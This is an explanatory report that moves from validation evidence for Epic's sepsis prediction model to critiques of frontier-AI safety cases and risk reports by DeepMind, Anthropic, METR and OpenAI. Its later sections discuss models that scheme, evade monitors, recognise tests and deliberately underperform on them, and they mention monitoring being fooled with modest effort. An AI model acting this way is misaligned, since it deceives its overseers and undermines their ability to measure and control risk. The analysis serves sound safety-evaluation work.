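A hospital could have learned of this problem from process evidence before anyone tested the model there. A reviewer who read how Epic built the model would have seen that Epic took its labels from billing codes, defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician acted, and used antibiotics as an input. A sepsis expert could have inferred from these choices that the model might be detecting treatment instead of disease.

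The reviewer needed to know what the labels meant, and a less detailed record would not have shown this. Epic could truthfully have stated that it had used hundreds of thousands of encounters and validated the results, and it could have received credit for both in a maturity score. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about how easily a hospital could find out what the labels meant. The researchers worried about the opacity of a proprietary model, while Epic said its customers had "complete transparency".

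Even the full record could not have shown how much the choices mattered. That required someone to compare the model's scores with what happened to patients and decide which scores came early enough to be useful. Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 were also product evidence, but they measured performance against a different requirement from the hospital's.

### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The Michigan validation appeared four months later, so it cannot have prompted the start of the work. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, a common clinical definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and organ damage. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic had begun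 recommending that the model be trained on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

Three studies from 2026 give a much better picture of this version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. Dutta and colleagues trained it on data from Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. All three studies used forms of the Sepsis-3 definition.

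| Study | Local training | AUC per hospital encounter | Correct alerts when the model catches about 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The comparison with version 1 is convincing because Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Most alerts were still false, and staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

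The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

Using the model can also affect the results of testing it. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably since the hospitals introduced version 2. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

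The result also depends on whether researchers score each patient once or assess individual predictions. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86 in the usual way, by taking one high score for each patient. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which left out any earlier false alarms. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62. False alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual predictions but got higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.86, for periods of four to twelve hours. Local training may explain some of the gap, but the methods also differed.

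### From one hospital to another

The Michigan researchers' 95% confidence interval for the AUC of version 1 was 0.62 to 0.64. That narrow range accounts only for chance variation in which patients were in the study, not for differences between hospitals, which turned out to be far larger.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Texas. At the same threshold of 6, the model issued alerts in 4.9% of 145,885 visits, compared with 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan. About 31% of the alerts were correct, compared with 12% at Michigan, but the model missed 3,180 of 5,433 sepsis cases (59%).

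One reason for such differences is the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Dutta and colleagues found a similar effect within one hospital group. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department, but 0.75 for those who were admitted. A hospital can therefore get a higher overall AUC by including many patients who are obviously not seriously ill.

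The frequency of sepsis also affects how many alerts are correct. Suppose another hospital had the sensitivity and false-alarm rate that version 1 had at Michigan, but only 2% of its patients developed sepsis. The share of correct alerts would be

(0.33 × 0.02) / (0.33 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98) ≈ 0.038

or about one in 26. In practice the false-alarm rate changes too. In the 2026 study, sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct (20% against 13%), because the model distinguished its patients much better.

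Hospitals may also define sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores for the same patients with three official definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals either. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Results can also change over time within one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

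Local training should reduce some of these problems, but it makes evidence from other hospitals harder to use. Each hospital that trains version 2 on its own data gets a different model under the same name. The four health systems in the 2026 study tested four such models, so their results cannot show exactly how a fifth would perform. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but they note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without doing so. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

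## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI models

A hospital can compare a sepsis model's alerts with what later happened to its patients. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly want to rule out disasters that have never happened, so they have no such outcomes to compare. Some publish safety cases, or risk reports with similar reasoning. Outside reviewers have begun to examine these documents, and many of their criticisms are about how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

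### Arguing from a framework

A developer could argue that a model is safe because of the rules it followed in making it. Lee and colleagues call this a guideline-based argument. It has two premises:

1. The system follows our framework.
2. No system that follows our framework poses unacceptable risk.

The conclusion is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. This must be true if both premises are, so the argument is valid. The second premise rules out any system that follows the framework and still poses unacceptable risk.

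The same reasoning would be valid for any framework, even one that only required developers to hold a safety meeting every Monday. An auditor could confirm the first premise from the minutes, but the second would be absurd, and the minutes could not support it. So a guideline-based argument is only as good as the reasons for believing its second premise.

That premise is stronger than the assumption McDermid questioned about software levels, because it is true only if the framework prevents unacceptable risk every time.

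A developer's good track record is limited evidence that its next model will be safe. If 20 models had followed a framework and all had turned out to be acceptably safe, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound would still allow up to 14% of such models to be too risky. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because people can observe harm but not risk. If each of the 20 models had carried a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance that none did. The next model is also likely to be more capable than any model in the record.

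The developer could instead write requirements about the model's behaviour into the framework. For example, it could require that a model fail every test of whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. This makes the second premise easier to believe for that risk, but the developer then needs test results to establish the first. Lee and colleagues expect real safety cases to mix several types of argument, and their list of evidence includes tests, formal methods and data from use.

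### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage their work on AI. Its requirements cover areas such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certificate means that an outside auditor found an organisation's management system met these requirements within a stated scope. It does not give a model's error rate or show that the model is safe.

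Suppose a certified company finds that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about medicines. It records the risk, assigns someone to reduce it and reviews progress each month. The company could keep its certificate throughout, because it is managing the problem as the standard requires. If the rate later fell to 0.1%, the certificate would not change.

A certificate, like the FDA's appraisals of software developers, is evidence about an organisation, and gives some reason to expect that somebody is looking for problems. To use it as the first premise of a guideline-based argument, a developer would also have to show that certified organisations do not release unacceptably risky models, which the standard does not guarantee.

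In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes only that emerging standards, including ISO 42001, inform its approach. This is weaker than claiming certification, and it does not describe how any particular model behaves. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited reviewers could check a safety case against the standard. They would also want those reviewers to verify that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards keep working.

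### DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers do not intend.

The argument uses two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to act without being caught, and *situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Let H stand for the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness. Then the argument is:

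H requires both S and A.

The model lacks S or lacks A.

Therefore, the model lacks H.

This argument is also valid. The first premise is a theory about how harm could happen. DeepMind supported the second with product evidence from *proxy tests*, tasks that stand in for an activity nobody can safely test.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby that aims for an argument so well supported that no credible remaining doubt could change its conclusion. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then searched each step for defeaters, worked out for themselves how a model could cause severe harm, and developed three counter-cases.

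The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear claim about inability, which avoided the harder task of proving that the model's goals were good. They called the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them publicly. They also found the case more open about its structure and some of its possible weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing frontier models.

### What the reviewers could not establish

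Many of the criticisms concern the scope of the claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the "model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research.

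The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case would remain valid. It relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which developers have commercial reasons to increase because it makes an AI product more useful. The reviewers therefore asked for an explanation of which observations would invalidate the case.

Some of the missing material may exist inside Google. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft of the paper near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with it. Their findings show that outsiders could not check parts of the argument, but they do not establish whether DeepMind had done the work.

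The criticism of the first premise is more serious because it concerns evidence that DeepMind did present. DeepMind cited expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the cited work and concluded that the sources supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

For stealth, DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding detection, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

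They offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

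The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were also accidents, so they do not directly refute a claim about scheming. But the CrowdStrike failure is evidence against an assumption DeepMind needed for its analogy, that ordinary oversight reliably prevents severe harm. If a model could cause severe harm with less than expert stealth, a test showing that it lacked expert stealth would not be enough to rule out that harm.

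### How much a failed test proves

The reviewers also asked how strongly the proxy tests supported the claim of inability. Two team members tried to weigh the evidence for both abilities using confirmation theory, which makes the same comparison as the likelihood ratio. The exercise forced them to think carefully, but they found the outputs "not directly useful".

Suppose a model without the real ability fails a proxy test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of inability. If the proxy is so hard or artificial that a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.6. These figures are invented, and a developer would struggle to find real ones without a model known to have the ability.

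Failing an easy test is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. A developer who wants to show that a model is highly capable has reason to choose hard tests instead. A test that ranks the best models well may therefore be a poor choice for showing that one of them is harmless.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that their concerns materially affected the safety case's scope and its usefulness for decisions. Their criticisms of the argument do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully, and DeepMind's conclusion may well have been right.

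### Anthropic's risk report

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has repeatedly agreed with a developer's conclusion while criticising the evidence for it. In October 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. *Misalignment* here means that a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

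Anthropic's argument has eight main claims and combines several kinds of evidence. The table condenses some of the claims and adds the kind of evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Product evidence about what they can do |
| Experience with earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely | The record of earlier Anthropic models |
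| Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely | Experiments on training processes |
| The processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it | Process evidence |
| The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Product evidence about how the models behave |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment | Evidence that monitoring, isolation and code review work |

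The four middle claims support a stronger one, that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Modest pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent; four with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 81. But if all four depend on the same ability to notice misalignment, a gap in that ability could leave the combined ratio much closer to 3.

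Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

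METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A reader who remembered only the second half of the heading could easily think that METR had endorsed Anthropic's argument.

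### A right conclusion with the wrong support

A parked car with a faulty pedestrian detector is no danger to anyone. Someone who thinks the car is safe because the detector works is right that it is safe, but their mistake about the detector will matter when the car moves.

The same thing can happen in a risk report. Let m be the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, c the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and s the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

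m × c × s.

All figures in the next table are invented upper limits. A limit of 100% means that the reviewer has no evidence for a lower one, not that the reviewer expects the worst.

| | m | c | s | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's view of the present model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer's view of the present model | 100% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Developer's view of a more capable model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
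| Reviewer's view of a more capable model | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The developer and the reviewer give the current model the same rating for different reasons. For its more capable successor, the developer's limit is still low, but the reviewer has almost no reassurance left. A good record with the current model would not settle the disagreement, because both expect one.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. In its earlier review of the report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

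METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Evidence of limited ability loses its value as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had *saturated*, meaning models scored too highly for the tests to reveal a limit any longer.

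If a model's limited ability no longer provides reassurance, developers have to rely more on safeguards, and somebody has to measure how well those safeguards work. The same blog post mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers (automated filters) that the company had not noticed earlier. A METR researcher gathered product evidence about a safeguard by spending weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software directly. In its June progress report, METR (2026) concluded only that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, although the researcher had managed it with modest effort.

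### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The documents from DeepMind and Anthropic mostly concern finished models. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers also write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

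Bu Shuqing summarises the guidelines in a Chinese news article, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"). The next table lists the activities the guidelines require and, separately, what those activities could reveal about behaviour. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without affecting other systems.

| Guideline | Activity on record | Possible finding about behaviour |
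|---|---|---|
| Review training data, repair flawed tasks and adjust the scoring | What reviewers checked and changed | None |
| Track whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them | How the team looked for this | How often it happens |
| Secure sandboxes and test them continually for weaknesses | Which tests the team ran | How well the sandboxes held |
| Monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour | Whether staff answered urgent alerts on time | What the model did, and how much of it the monitors caught |
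| Have a colleague write a dissent report | The objections and the training team's reply | None of its own |
| Get approval from senior leaders, each with a veto | Who approved the run | None |
| Investigate serious incidents and publish the results | Who investigated, and how | What the model did and why |

Four of the seven rows could produce evidence about how the model or its safeguards behave. A team could complete most of these activities regardless of the results. For instance, it could track test recognition conscientiously and find that the model recognises 80% of its tests as tests. The senior leaders would then have to decide whether 80% was acceptable.

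Some guidelines specify which decision follows from a finding. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers also need a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case.

The dissent report is a sensible response to Rushby's worry that a custom-made argument may have few readers who want to find its mistakes. The report's author still works for the company, but has an explicit duty to look for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond to the report. Bu reports that OpenAI was already introducing the guidelines internally and expected to keep changing them.

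### Careful development and testing at the end

Habli warned in 2010 of the inductive gap between a rigorous process and a low failure rate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the opposite habit of relying on product evidence. They object that most published work on frontier safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, where the developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and argues that it is safe to deploy.

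In established safety engineering, work on the safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, where engineers test how a bird strike affects an engine but also rely on design decisions made long before the test. For a frontier model, such decisions might include changing the training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or considering the risks of a new design whose reasoning is harder to read.

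Feakins and colleagues think a safe organisation may matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand, and they reject the suggestion that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers had already decided, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

Their position is compatible with the 2010 paper, because neither a careful process nor a final round of tests is enough by itself. But the comparison with aircraft engines is less reassuring for a learned component. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will change the stress on it, but a team that removes documents about weapons from the training data has to test the model to find out what it can still work out.

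Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for linking evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why those particular results justify so broad a claim. DeepMind's case did include such an explanation, so Barrett and colleagues could find fault with it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence throughout development. Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is closer to Greenblatt's view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra considers companies' current claims too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants outside investigators to test specific hypotheses about risk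 and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators.

### When a model recognises a test

Testing is also less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A frontier model may detect that a task looks artificial and behave differently than it would in real use. The Epic Sepsis Model doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same score to the same patient record whether or not researchers are studying it.

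Suppose a model would misbehave in a share p of real situations. It recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in use. It will then misbehave in only (1 − r)p of the tests. After n independent tests without misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on p is no longer 3/n but about

3 / ((1 − r)n).

The next table applies this to 3,000 clean tests.

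| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | No limit |

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300 unrecognised ones. A team could compensate with more tests if it knew the recognition rate r, but r is hard to measure. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions underestimates r. Recognition may also be most common in the dramatic scenarios that developers care about most. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

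The problem also affects tests of ability. A low score normally suggests that a model cannot do a task, but a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly. This is a particular problem for DeepMind's argument, because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness. A low score for situational awareness could mean that the model has little of it, or that it has enough to recognise the test and hide its ability. The second explanation may be unlikely for a particular model, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

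Evidence from ordinary use is less vulnerable. METR relied on what many people had seen Claude Opus 4.6 do outside tests when it took into account the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. But such evidence arrives only after release, which is too late for a developer deciding whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe.

Even a model that never recognises a test can get a misleadingly good result if its training resembled the test too closely. Cotra points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. As with leakage, a reviewer would need to know which scenarios the developers used in training.
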